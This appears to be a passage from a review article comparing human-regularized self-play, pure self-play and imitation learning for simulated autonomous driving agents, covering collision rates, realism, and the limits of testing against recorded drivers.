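| Method | Human driving used | Completed drives | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
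| SMART (imitation) | 30 minutes | 37.9% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Pure self-play | None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Human-regularized self-play | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Human-regularized self-play | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Human-regularized self-play | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
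| Human-regularized self-play | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Cars trained with 30 minutes of human driving data caused a third as many collisions as cars trained by self-play alone. They also caused fewer than half as many as SMART, which was trained on 52 days of data, about 2,500 times as much. SMART's low completion rate is less informative, because its training doesn't reward reaching a destination. Ten minutes of human data was too little, because the cars caused fewer collisions than those trained without human data but were involved in more overall. Increasing the data beyond three hours made little difference.

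Human data did not help on every measure. Cars trained with 30 minutes of it left the road more than twice as often as cars trained by pure self-play, so the share of completed drives was almost the same. They may have copied this from the clone, which completed only 37% of drives on its own. Cars in the 2024 study also left the road more often as the penalty for deviating from the clone's behavior increased.

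The collisions that human-regularized cars still caused were less severe. Of their at-fault collisions, 2.0% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely, compared with 23.3% for pure self-play cars.

Cornelisse and colleagues also measured how human the driving looked. Thirty minutes of data raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. SMART still scored highest, at 0.755. Much of the improvement came from the cars driving more slowly. Pure self-play cars were on average 13.3 meters ahead of or behind the human driver's position along the road, but only 2.4 meters to one side. Human data reduced these gaps to 5.6 and 1.3 meters. In videos, the cars trained with human data followed at a greater distance, cut in less and yielded at junctions.

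It is unclear why a simple clone helped realism here but barely helped in Chang and colleagues' study. The 2026 cars were trained with 20 times as much self-play, but the two studies also used different simulators and sets of actions.

The 30 minutes also doesn't include all the human information the cars received. Their self-play took place in scenes from Waymo's recordings, which supplied the roads, the starting positions and each car's destination. The pure self-play cars had the same advantage, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups. Maps are cheaper to collect than driving records, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a driving agent without recordings from that city. But a map doesn't show how local drivers behave, which matters if their habits differ from those in the original data.

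Some researchers still prefer to train without human examples. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that the 2024 method ties cars to recorded behavior and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. The 2026 results weaken this objection, since the cars far outperformed their clone and completed as many drives as pure self-play, but their higher rate of leaving the road is a real drawback. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without human examples, giving each type its own rewards and way of moving. Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent difference in performance between an agent that drove one car among mixed traffic and one that also drove up to ten of the other cars.

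### Recorded drivers can't react

All three human-regularized studies used recordings to represent people. A recorded driver repeats the same movements whatever the agent does. It won't brake when the agent's car pulls out in front of it, and it may hit the agent's car from behind if the agent stops where the original driver kept going. This is why Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately.

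Recordings can therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it would be among people who brake and steer around it. They can also hide problems. A live driver might swerve or brake hard when the agent cuts in, but the recorded driver carries on, and the test detects a problem only if the cars collide.

Testing against recordings also favors human-like agents, because the other drivers were responding to the person the agent replaces. If one of them slowed down to let that person merge, an agent that merges at the same moment will have room, but one that merges two seconds later may not, even if a live driver would have let it in. Testing with cloned proxies in Overcooked was similarly biased toward agents trained with clones.

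An agent can also learn to drive well among recorded drivers without becoming a better driver in general. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars among recorded drivers instead of by self-play. These cars caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of drives with recordings, the lowest rates in the study, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of drives with copies of themselves, which react to other cars, unlike the recordings.

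Performance also depends on how much the cars have to coordinate. More than 70% of the vehicle paths in the 2024 study never crossed another vehicle's path. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes of the 2026 study, human-regularized cars caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of drives. Some of these collisions were practically unavoidable because a recorded car cut in abruptly. The human-regularized cars still did better than pure self-play and SMART.

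### Toward real roads

Neither the Gigaflow agent nor the human-regularized agents drove among live people in these studies. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and gave their agent the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses these limits by training agents on images through self-play and then adapting them to real-world observations. Sisask and colleagues consider their cars unfit for Tartu's streets because the cars still crash too often and obey traffic rules inconsistently.

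The trucking company PlusAI is developing self-play for commercial use. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method as a way to train autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events, such as a hesitant driver joining the highway just as another drifts out of lane. This is a reason to train with self-play, but not evidence that other drivers find the trucks easy to deal with.

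Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real driving can settle whether an agent is compatible with people. As a step toward that, they suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality. Researchers could then see who brakes and who gives way, and ask the drivers which cars they would rather meet.
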